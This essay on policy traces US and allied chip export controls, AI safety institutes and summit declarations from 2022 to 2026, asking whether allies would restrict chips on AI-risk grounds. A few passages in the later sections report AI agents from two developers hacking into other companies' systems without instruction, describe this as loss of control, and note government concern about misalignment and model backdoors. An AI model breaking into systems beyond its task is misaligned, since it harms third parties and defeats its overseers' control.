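# AI safety language and allied chip controls after the 2025 Paris summit

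## Chip controls and AI safety institutions before 2025

Chip controls are export restrictions on advanced computer chips, the machines and materials used to make them, and the servicing of those machines. The United States introduced the current controls in October 2022 to hold back China's progress in military technology and artificial intelligence (AI), and Japan and the Netherlands adopted related measures in 2023. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain founded the first in November 2023, and the United States, Japan, South Korea and the European Union set up similar bodies within about a year.

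Chip controls and AI safety institutions developed separately, although many of the same governments took part in both. They are connected because the most capable AI models need very large amounts of computing power, and no country makes the necessary chips alone. In 2025 the US government stopped presenting its AI policy as protection against catastrophic risk, meaning AI that causes mass casualties or escapes human control. The EU, Japan and South Korea kept their safety institutions. American chip controls would not work without the machines, materials and memory that they and their neighbours supply, so it matters whether they would keep following those controls, lead restrictions of their own or withdraw from the joint effort.

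### Who supplies an advanced AI chip

A chip is designed, then fabricated (its circuits are printed onto a silicon wafer), then assembled and tested. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading AI processors, and Taiwan's TSMC fabricates nearly all of them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, sits beside each processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. The South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's HBM.

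The machines inside the factories come from a different group of firms. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is a good guide to them. American companies are the only or dominant makers of several kinds of equipment, such as the machines that lay thin films on the wafer and those that etch patterns into them, and almost every Chinese chip factory uses some American equipment.

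Dutch and Japanese companies make most lithography machines, which shine light through a patterned plate, the photomask, to transfer the circuit to the wafer. Shorter wavelengths can print finer lines. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). ASML of the Netherlands is their only maker, and it depends on the German firm Carl Zeiss for the mirrors that steer the light. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and ASML competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan to sell them. In 2019, by CSIS's figures, Dutch and Japanese companies together held more than 99 per cent of the world market in steppers and scanners, the machines that expose the wafer. Japanese firms also lead in several tools for making photomasks and in very pure chemicals. For example, they dominate the market for high-end photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, according to Che in *How US-Japan-Netherlands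 agreement on chip export restrictions may play out in China*.

A chip factory needs every production step, so the few firms that supply the equipment for one step can stop production. A plant with excellent etching machines but no suitable scanner cannot make advanced chips. Customers cannot easily find a new supplier because the cost of staying at the leading edge has driven most competitors out. Analysts call a step held by so few firms a chokepoint. China's leading lithography company, SMEE, was more than fifteen years behind the Dutch and Japanese makers in the chips its DUV scanners could produce. CSIS judged that China would probably need decades to replace the equipment that the United States had stopped selling if it worked alone, but might have recovered in a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. These are a think tank's estimates about a hypothetical, but the gap between them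 explains why the US government cared so much about what the Dutch and Japanese governments would do.

### Licences, foreign-made goods and backfilling

An export licence is a government's permission to send particular goods to a particular buyer abroad. The Dutch order of June 2023, published in the official gazette as Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), prohibits exporting listed advanced chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands without a licence from the trade minister. Applicants must name the destination, the recipient and the end user, and customs may ask for the sales contract and a declaration of what the equipment is for. The minister can attach conditions to a licence and can revoke it later if the applicant gave false information or broke the conditions, or for reasons of foreign and security policy. Because few Dutch companies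 make such equipment, the ministry expected 24 applications initially and about 20 a year after that.

A licence requirement restricts exports without banning them outright, and its severity depends on how officials treat applications. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Department of Commerce, issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Under this rule, officials start from a presumption of denial for most applications, which in practice means refusal, but they decide case by case where a factory in China belongs to a company from the United States or a listed friendly country. Shortly after the rule came out, the Commerce Department gave Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers one-year authorisations to keep equipping their Chinese plants. A government can also tighten its practice without publishing the change, and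 CSIS pointed out that the Dutch could move from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial in this way.

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) lets the United States claim control over goods made abroad with American technology, although national export law normally stops at the border. The version for advanced computing has two tests, which the Bureau of Industry and Security set out in the same 2022 rule. First, the item must be of a listed kind, such as a chip above a set performance level, and must either be the direct product of specified American software or technology or come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Second, the seller must know that the item, or something containing it, is bound for China. An item that meets both tests needs an American licence even if it never enters the United States. For example, if a Taiwanese factory uses American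 tools to make an AI processor for a Chinese customer, the seller has to apply to Washington for a licence. Taiwan's government announced that it would support enforcement.

The rule cannot cover every sale, because a foreign company may build a machine without the American inputs that trigger it. The company could then engage in backfilling, selling to a restricted buyer what another country's suppliers may no longer sell. Before 2022, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers had little reason to compete in the markets that American firms dominated, since they would have spent billions on research for a small and unprofitable share. CSIS argued that the American withdrawal from China could have changed this. A rival with the Chinese market to itself might have found the research worth funding, and then used the resulting product to challenge American firms elsewhere. In that case, the United States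 would have lost revenue, strengthened its competitors and barely slowed China.

### The joint controls, 2022 to 2024

The Dutch government had stopped granting licences for EUV scanners to China in 2019, three years before the general American rule. That rule, which began to take effect on 7 October 2022, was much broader. It required licences for advanced AI chips, for computers containing them, and for tools to make three classes of chip in China: logic chips at the 16-nanometre generation or better, DRAM memory chips at 18 nanometres or less, and NAND storage chips with 128 layers or more. Tools useful only for advanced chips needed a licence for any Chinese factory, while more general tools needed one only if the factory made advanced chips. SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, therefore faced refusal on both kinds of tool at its 14-nanometre plants but could still buy general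 tools for its older 28-nanometre ones. The rule also required licences for Americans who supported advanced chip production in China.

Washington consulted its allies beforehand but acted alone. In late January 2023, Madhani (2023) of the Associated Press reported, citing a single unnamed source, that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to join. No government published a text. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because details remained open. People with knowledge of the talks confirmed that the terms included limits on advanced lithography exports to China and a promise not to backfill.

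On 8 March 2023, the Dutch minister for foreign trade, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament about the new controls. In her letter, Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), she said the government would have preferred to act through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 member states agree on lists of sensitive goods. Because Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member, she chose a national list, which EU law permits on grounds of public security or human rights. The same day, ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) confirmed that the company would need licences for its most advanced immersion DUV systems, which use a film of water between lens and wafer to sharpen the image.

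The order took effect on 1 September 2023. Its annex requires a licence for a scanner that uses light of 193 nanometres or longer, can print features of 45 nanometres or less, and can align one layer on another to within 1.5 nanometres. The annex defines the smallest printable feature as 0.25 times the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens gathers. A typical immersion machine has an aperture of 1.35, which gives about 36 nanometres. A dry machine using the same light reaches about 0.93, which gives about 52 nanometres, so the control does not cover it. The alignment test narrows the control to the newer immersion models.

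Japan published its export rules for chipmaking equipment on 23 May 2023, and they took effect on 23 July, according to CSIS's translation of the official documents, *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. The rules cover 23 kinds of item. IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors* lists eleven for depositing films, four for lithography, three each for cleaning and etching, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. This range matters because Japanese firms were among the most likely to supply replacements for American deposition and etching tools.

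The partners kept adjusting their controls. On 17 October 2023 the Bureau announced two rules that updated and widened the original American controls, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). From 7 September 2024 the Dutch government required licences for more types of DUV equipment, and it stressed in *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) that it would judge each application separately. In December 2024 the Bureau added high-bandwidth memory, South Korea's most important contribution to AI hardware, to the American controls.

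Only the United States openly named China as the target of its chip controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security named China throughout its 2022 rule and gave Chinese military modernisation and surveillance as reasons. The Dutch government described its step as "country-neutral" in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), and Japan's trade minister said he had no single country in mind. Both countries' controls formally apply to many destinations, and the Dutch controls cover everywhere outside the EU. Few observers accepted these claims of neutrality. Allen, Benson and Putnam, in CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*, interpreted the neutrality as a likely attempt to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation. That seems right, since the January talks were reportedly meant to restrict sales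 to China.

### Bletchley, Seoul and the safety institutes

Two months after the Dutch order took effect, many of the same governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the AI Safety Summit of 1–2 November 2023. Britain had called the summit to settle next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The 28 countries that agreed a joint text with the EU included the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, as well as China, but not Taiwan.

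That text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), uses "safety" both broadly and narrowly. Broadly, the signatories wanted AI that is trustworthy and respects human rights, and they listed privacy, fairness and bias among the matters needing attention. More narrowly, they saw particular safety risks at the "frontier", which they defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, along with some specialised systems that could do comparable harm. They warned that people might deliberately misuse such models, or that the models might not act as humans intend. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional.

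This description applies to developers of any nationality. The signatories placed a "particularly strong responsibility" on developers of unusually powerful systems and asked them to be open about how they measure and limit harmful capabilities. The governments' own commitments were modest. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies suited to them, while accepting that national approaches might differ. They did not mention chips or export controls, and they did not limit how much compute a developer could use.

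The next summit met in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts only 11 signatories to its declaration, including the EU, compared with 29 at Bletchley. China did not sign the leaders' text, and the Netherlands took part in it only through the EU. The Seoul leaders treated innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety, so the focus had already widened beyond catastrophic risk. Sixteen companies, mostly American but including China's Zhipu AI, made a more demanding commitment. They promised to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. The promise was voluntary, but it was the closest the summits came to a rule that might require a developer to stop.

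Meanwhile, governments set up bodies that could examine the AI models themselves. UK ministers told Parliament that Britain had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute to build public-sector capability for safety testing and research. Other governments later set up similar bodies.

| Body | Founded | Where it sat in government |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
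| US AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Department of Commerce |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| European AI Office | Early 2024 | European Commission |
| South Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute |

The European office also had to help enforce the EU's AI Act, while the others began chiefly as centres of testing, research and guidance. In the United States, the safety institute and the export-control bureau were separate offices within the Department of Commerce, so for a time the same department assessed the risks of frontier models and decided which chips China could buy.

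At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their work on the science of AI safety. This led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its early technical work included joint testing exercises, common methods and research on the risks of synthetic content. The network's membership partly overlapped with that of the chip coalition. Japan and the United States belonged to both, but the Netherlands, the ally with the strongest chokepoint in the chip supply chain, had no institute in the network and was represented through the EU.

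### Whom each policy reaches

The chip controls of 2022 to 2024 restrict sales mainly by the buyer's country. A seller needs a licence to export certain AI processors to a Chinese company, and will probably be refused one. The same processors can be sold to a data centre in Texas without a licence, whatever model the owner intends to train on them. The Bletchley signatories instead focused on the most powerful models, wherever they came from.

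*Sovereign by necessity?*, a University of Surrey preprint by Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), observes that a small number of firms in the United States and China produce the most capable models, and that two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. The examples it uses to define the category, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, SpaceXAI's Grok and Google's Gemini, are all American. A restriction on compute justified by catastrophic risk and applied evenly would therefore affect American companies as well as Chinese ones, and probably the American ones first. Allies that joined the existing controls were helping the United States against a rival, whereas an ally that wanted chips withheld on safety grounds would be asking it to accept limits on its own leading firms.

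## How American and allied language on AI risk diverged after Paris

An ally would ask the United States to accept such limits only if the ally feared advanced AI more than the US government did, or for different reasons. Official texts are the best public evidence of those fears, although a government can sign a warning while giving up almost nothing. The language in American texts changed twice between February 2025 and November 2026. Officials first stopped describing AI as something that could cause severe harm regardless of who built it. After American models had broken into outside computer systems, officials returned to part of that description in different terms.

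### The Paris summit of February 2025

France and India hosted the third AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Governments and AI companies had earlier agreed to use the meeting to define red lines for AI, according to TVC News. A red line here is a level of risk that would require countries to act together to reduce it. The summit ended without common thresholds, which would have been a natural next step after the sixteen companies at Seoul promised to set their own.

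The signatories of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) wanted AI to be "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". In the paragraph on governance, which ThePrint quotes, they called for a "global reflection" on safety, sustainable development, innovation, international law, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property. Safety was now one item in a long list, whereas the Bletchley signatories had singled out frontier models and written of catastrophic harm.

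China, France, Germany and India signed the summit declaration, but the United States and Britain did not. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) gives 58 countries and Dawn's *UK, US refuse to sign AI declaration* (2025) gives 61 signatories, perhaps because some reporters counted the EU and the African Union Commission and others did not.

J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reported his main objections. He said that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", that AI had to remain free from ideological bias, and that the EU's rules on online services and privacy imposed unacceptable costs on small companies. He also warned, without naming China, against cheap technology from authoritarian regimes, which he said meant "chaining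 your nation to an authoritarian master". The Chinese start-up DeepSeek had released a strong reasoning model only weeks earlier. Vance described dangers from authoritarian suppliers and from overregulation, but said little about what a powerful model might do regardless of who controlled it.

The US government did not immediately explain why it had refused to sign, according to Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*, so Vance's speech is the nearest thing to a stated reason. A British government spokesperson gave a different reason, saying that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security" (quoted from the Guardian in HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*). This may have been a convenient explanation for a government that wanted to stay on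 good terms with Washington, but taken at face value, it means Britain objected that the declaration contained too little about serious danger.

People who worried about catastrophic risk also disliked the statement. Anthropic, an American AI developer that presents itself as focused on safety, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) quoted the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose, who wrote that a more optimistic view of the technology had displaced that of the "AI doomers", an unfriendly name for people who expect AI to end in disaster.

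The American refusal to sign the Paris summit statement is weak evidence of a split over catastrophic risk, because the statement barely dealt with it. The split over regulation was also smaller than Vance's tone suggested. French President Emmanuel Macron said in his closing address that he too wanted to cut red tape, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said the EU planned to reduce bureaucratic hurdles. Macron still thought people would reject AI as unreliable if governments did not regulate it. Both sides had moved away from the positions they took at the Bletchley summit, the Americans further than the Europeans.

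### What the White House dropped and kept in 2025

The fullest account of the new American position came five months later, in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in it. The plan opens by placing the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and presents most of what follows as a way to win that race.

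America's AI Action Plan does not use the words "catastrophic" or "existential", or the phrase "AI safety". It praises President Trump for rescinding Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which it says "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". It also tells the National Institute of Standards and Technology to remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. These cuts mainly affected topics covered by the broad meaning of safety used at the Bletchley summit.

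Much of the narrower meaning survived. The White House wrote that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", and listed cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. These are largely the hazards that had most concerned the Bletchley signatories. The White House asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Department of Commerce, to work with developers to test frontier models for these risks.

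America's AI Action Plan gives a different reason for testing. It describes the dangers in American frontier models as likely to be "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". On this view, a government examines an American model partly to learn what a Chinese one will be able to do a little later. The plan also calls for CAISI to check foreign models for backdoors, meaning hidden ways into a system, and Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. Officials could still find that an American model is dangerous in itself, but the plan recommends no particular response to such a finding and does not ask developers to hold a model back.

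The White House plan also acknowledged that no one understands frontier models well. It said that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It proposed a research programme under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the military's research funder, on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), AI control (the study of ways to keep a model within bounds) and adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to inputs meant to mislead it). Researchers who fear losing control of AI work on the same problems, but the plan's stated motive was that armed forces cannot rely on a system they cannot predict. The Bletchley signatories had warned that models that do not act as humans intend could cause serious harm, whereas the plan treated this fault mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence.

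The White House came closest to accepting regulation in the biosecurity part of the plan. Laboratories order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, which can screen orders to catch customers trying to assemble a dangerous pathogen. The White House wanted to require every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers. It asked for enforcement and rejected "voluntary attestation" as insufficient. It also wanted suppliers to share data about suspicious customers, and allies to adopt the same system. The administration was thus willing to impose requirements to address an AI-related danger, although they applied to laboratories and DNA suppliers rather than AI developers.

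America's AI Action Plan criticises international efforts to govern AI, including those of the United Nations, the G7, the G20 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It says too many such efforts have produced burdensome regulations or "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas", and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It calls for American diplomats to argue for approaches that favour innovation and counter authoritarian influence. The plan does not mention the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

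The plan describes compute as a source of national power. The White House called it essential to "both economic dynamism and novel military capabilities", and concluded that denying it to foreign adversaries was a matter of geostrategic competition and national security. It wanted stricter enforcement of export controls, possibly including a way to verify where chips are, and wanted allies to adopt the American controls. At home it wanted faster permits for data centres and more electricity to run them, and it discussed American developers' supply of compute only as something to increase.

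### New names for the testing bodies

The British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February, the month of the Paris summit, and the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June. By November 2026, the governments that met in Paris were calling the international network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. That name also omits "safety", which would make it acceptable to a government that disliked the word. Japan's institute kept its original name.

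The American office does not seem to have lost work when it was renamed. The White House gave CAISI a part in more than a dozen of the plan's recommendations, from testing frontier models to setting security standards for data centres. Several of these were new intelligence and security tasks, so the office moved closer in purpose to a national security agency, though it continued to examine models. In Britain, the change fitted the complaint Starmer's spokesperson had made in Paris about neglected national security questions.

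"Security" usually concerns deliberate harm by an enemy or a criminal, while "safety" also covers accidents and machines that misbehave without anyone directing them. A government that speaks only of security could therefore overlook a model that escapes its developer's control. By the autumn of 2026 this worry was no longer hypothetical, and both American and allied officials had to decide how to describe it.

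### Washington's partial return to risk language

The first official texts of 2026 showed little sign of change. In March the White House proposed a national policy framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulators, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). The framework's protections mostly concerned children, free speech and intellectual property. International texts had moved in the same direction. The New Delhi Declaration, from the summit India hosted after Paris, emphasised the security of AI systems and "industry-led voluntary measures", according to MeriTalk, which contrasted it with Bletchley's focus on safety.

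Cyberattacks caused the first real shift. In May 2026 the White House prepared an executive order that would have let the government examine powerful models before their release. Trump called off the signing on 21 May. The blog post *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes his explanation that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". He signed a revised version on 2 June (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*).

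The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), first directs officials to develop classified tests of how well an AI model can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

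By its own terms, this section of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Developers can refuse to take part, and officials may look only for cyber capabilities. Even so, an administration that had taken office promising to remove barriers now accepted that officials might need to examine an American company's model before other people received it. The 2025 plan had asked for such tests, and the order added a threshold and specified when in the release timetable they would take place.

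The subject became harder to avoid over the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had hacked into other companies' systems. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies met at the White House and announced a one-page accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the company signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign.

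Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight that the companies agreed to. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (how closely their behaviour matches what developers intend), with particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It must also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks whether these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings. The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, and the companies will work out standards among themselves.

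The clause about unintended hacking marks a change from 2025. A model that breaks into a system without being told to is a small example of the loss of control that safety researchers have long warned about. The American president signed a text that treats this as a fault in American models, with no foreign adversary involved. He called the commitments "morally binding", which in practice means no court can enforce them, though the signatories left open turning them into laws or regulations later.

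The accord's full title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition of the new term within 60 days. People who write about AI risk usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the accord uses the term for AI in general, following Trump's preference. A reader who knows the older meaning could easily think the accord is stronger than it is, but the name is not an official warning.

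The US had meanwhile begun talking to China about AI. On 20 September the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty. After Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, later that week, the US government announced an incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. The Chinese government's statement called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to the Express Tribune.

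An agreement to exchange incident reports makes sense only if both governments think that an accident in one country could hurt the other. That reasoning is much closer to Bletchley's than to Vance's speech. But the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the talks had excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. American officials were prepared to discuss shared danger with China and to keep chips from it, but they treated these as separate matters. This separation would have given no encouragement to an ally hoping that Washington would justify chip controls by the danger of AI itself.

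Trump did not accept that new risks called for slower development, and on the day of the accord he vowed not to "stifle" the technology. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had argued for slowing frontier development, signed the accord and told reporters it was only "a start".

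The older vocabulary remained in American public life outside the White House. *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft of a federal AI law from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, uses the term "catastrophic risks". Anthropic warned potential investors in a leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Reuters reporting that Basu cites. The president's language is therefore not that of the whole country, although his officials run the export controls.

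### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

Macron convened about fifty political leaders, company heads and researchers on 9 November 2026, some at the Élysée Palace and many by video. The meeting followed up on contacts at the G7 summit in Evian in June, where leaders had discussed child safety, supply-chain security, incident sharing and AI infrastructure, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The French presidency published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch government published it the next day as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

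The signatories returned to AI risk, which the 2025 statement had omitted. They committed to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, and named two groups of risk: dangerous misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". No American text of the period describes the second group as plainly. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

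Most of the remaining commitments fall on developers. They promised to disclose what their models can do, where the models fail and what risks they know of. They also promised to build ways to shut down any model they control, including while they are training it or using it only inside the company. A model can do damage before anyone sells it, which tests before release would miss. The developers acknowledged the risk that people could remove the safeguards from models whose parameters are public, but wanted to preserve the benefits of releasing models this way. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised a need to clarify who is liable when AI causes large-scale damage across borders.

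The signatories hedged several of these promises. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing practices. Governments will only explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency announced neither a timetable nor penalties. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the text was too weak. The text contains no shared limits on risk, and in this respect it is weaker than the 2024 Seoul commitments, which it cites with approval. Under those commitments, a company might have to hold a model back.

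According to the published lists of signatories, the United States did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussion. The lists differ on which of its allies signed. The Government of the Netherlands lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). Stanciuc, writing later the same day, lists six states and ten companies. That list omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adds Sakana AI.

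An official list from a signatory government deserves more weight than a news report. However, the nine states on the Dutch list are the host and the eight countries whose leaders attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), so Dutch officials may have counted attendees as signatories. Japan probably signed, but the evidence is mixed. The Netherlands is on both lists, while South Korea, Germany, China and the EU as a body are on neither. The text remained open to new signatories.

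The Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, used the occasion to call for more exchange between countries on assessing risk, and pointed to the expertise of Japan's institute. She added that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered the expertise of the AI Security Institute and said he would put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Both leaders offered technical help, and neither is on record as asking for limits on computing power.

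The declaration does not mention chips, compute or export controls. The closest it comes is the promise about shutdown, which might require a developer to stop a training run and leave its processors idle. The developer would make that decision, and stopping the run would not affect how many chips the company could buy.

### Where the governments differ

The main texts name overlapping risks and treat compute very differently.

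| Text | Date | Issued or signed by | Risks named | Compute or chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris summit statement | 11 February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China and the EU; not the US or UK | Safety, in a list with rights, sustainability and other concerns | No limits reported |
| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | White House | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; foreign backdoors | More for the US and its partners, less for adversaries |
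| Executive order on frontier models | 2 June 2026 | White House | Advanced cyber capabilities | None |
| US–China incident channel | Proposed 20 September 2026 | US and China | AI incidents that threaten national security | US excluded chip controls from the talks |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Trump and six companies | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; unintended hacking | None reported |
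| Paris Declaration | 9 November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies on the Dutch list; not the US | Cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse; misalignment; loss of control | None |

The United States and its allies disagreed about the risks themselves in 2025, but that disagreement had narrowed considerably by the end of 2026. The American plan and the Paris Declaration both mention cyberattacks and biological weapons, and cyberattacks dominate recent official speech on both sides of the Atlantic. Von der Leyen warned that advanced AI could unleash hacking on an unprecedented scale, according to SecurityWeek's *Artificial Intelligence* news page. The remaining disagreement is mostly about loss of control. The Paris signatories named it as a category of danger, whereas the White House addressed one example, unintended hacking, after it had happened. This difference matters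 because a government that considers the whole category may prepare for accidents that have not occurred yet, but it does not mean that either side denies the danger.

The wider gap is over who should decide whether a model is safe enough. In Paris the signatories committed to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that competent national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. The White House leaves the standards to the companies, lets them choose whether to give access to their models, and rules out using its June order to create a licence. Allied governments have not been consistent on this either, as their domestic laws show, and the declaration does not bind them to pass new ones, but their approach still points in a different direction from the American one. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both texts within six weeks, which suggests that developers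 do not yet find the two approaches hard to reconcile.

Vocabulary is the least reliable guide to policy. Britain removed "safety" from its institute's name but later offered the institute's help in Paris, while the US government began using the field's most alarming term as a synonym for ordinary AI. Anyone judging by words alone would have overestimated both the American retreat in 2025 and the return in 2026.

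In these texts, only the American government treats restricting compute as a goal, and its reason is rivalry with other states. The governments that wrote most directly about loss of control did not propose withholding any chips because of it. They also only partly overlap with the governments that control the chip supply. The Netherlands signed the strongest text, and Japan probably did too, but South Korea and Germany, whose firms supply the memory and the EUV mirrors, did not.

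## The view that allies will follow Washington

Allied governments may restrict chip exports because they depend on American technology, markets and military protection, and could lose a great deal by refusing a determined request from Washington. These reasons are unrelated to concern about losing control of AI. On this view, allies will keep following the chip controls whether American officials talk about catastrophic risk, rivalry with China or "Super Intelligence".

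### Weaponized interdependence

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman provided the theory behind this view in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argued that economic networks tend to concentrate, whereas many people had expected globalisation to spread power by making every country depend on many others. For example, a bank joins the payment system that other banks already use, which makes the system more attractive to the next bank. Eventually a few hubs carry most of the traffic, and everyone else has to connect through them.

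A state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which one guard could observe every cell. The state can also deny others access to the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. It suspended Iranian banks again in 2018 after President Trump reimposed sanctions, even though European governments opposed his policy and wanted trade with Iran to continue.

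The theory applies only if the network has hubs that users cannot easily go around and the state has legal authority over the companies that run them. The state also needs laws and agencies that can turn this authority into orders. Farrell and Newman argued that the United States could spy through its internet companies but lacked comparable legal means to cut other countries off from them.

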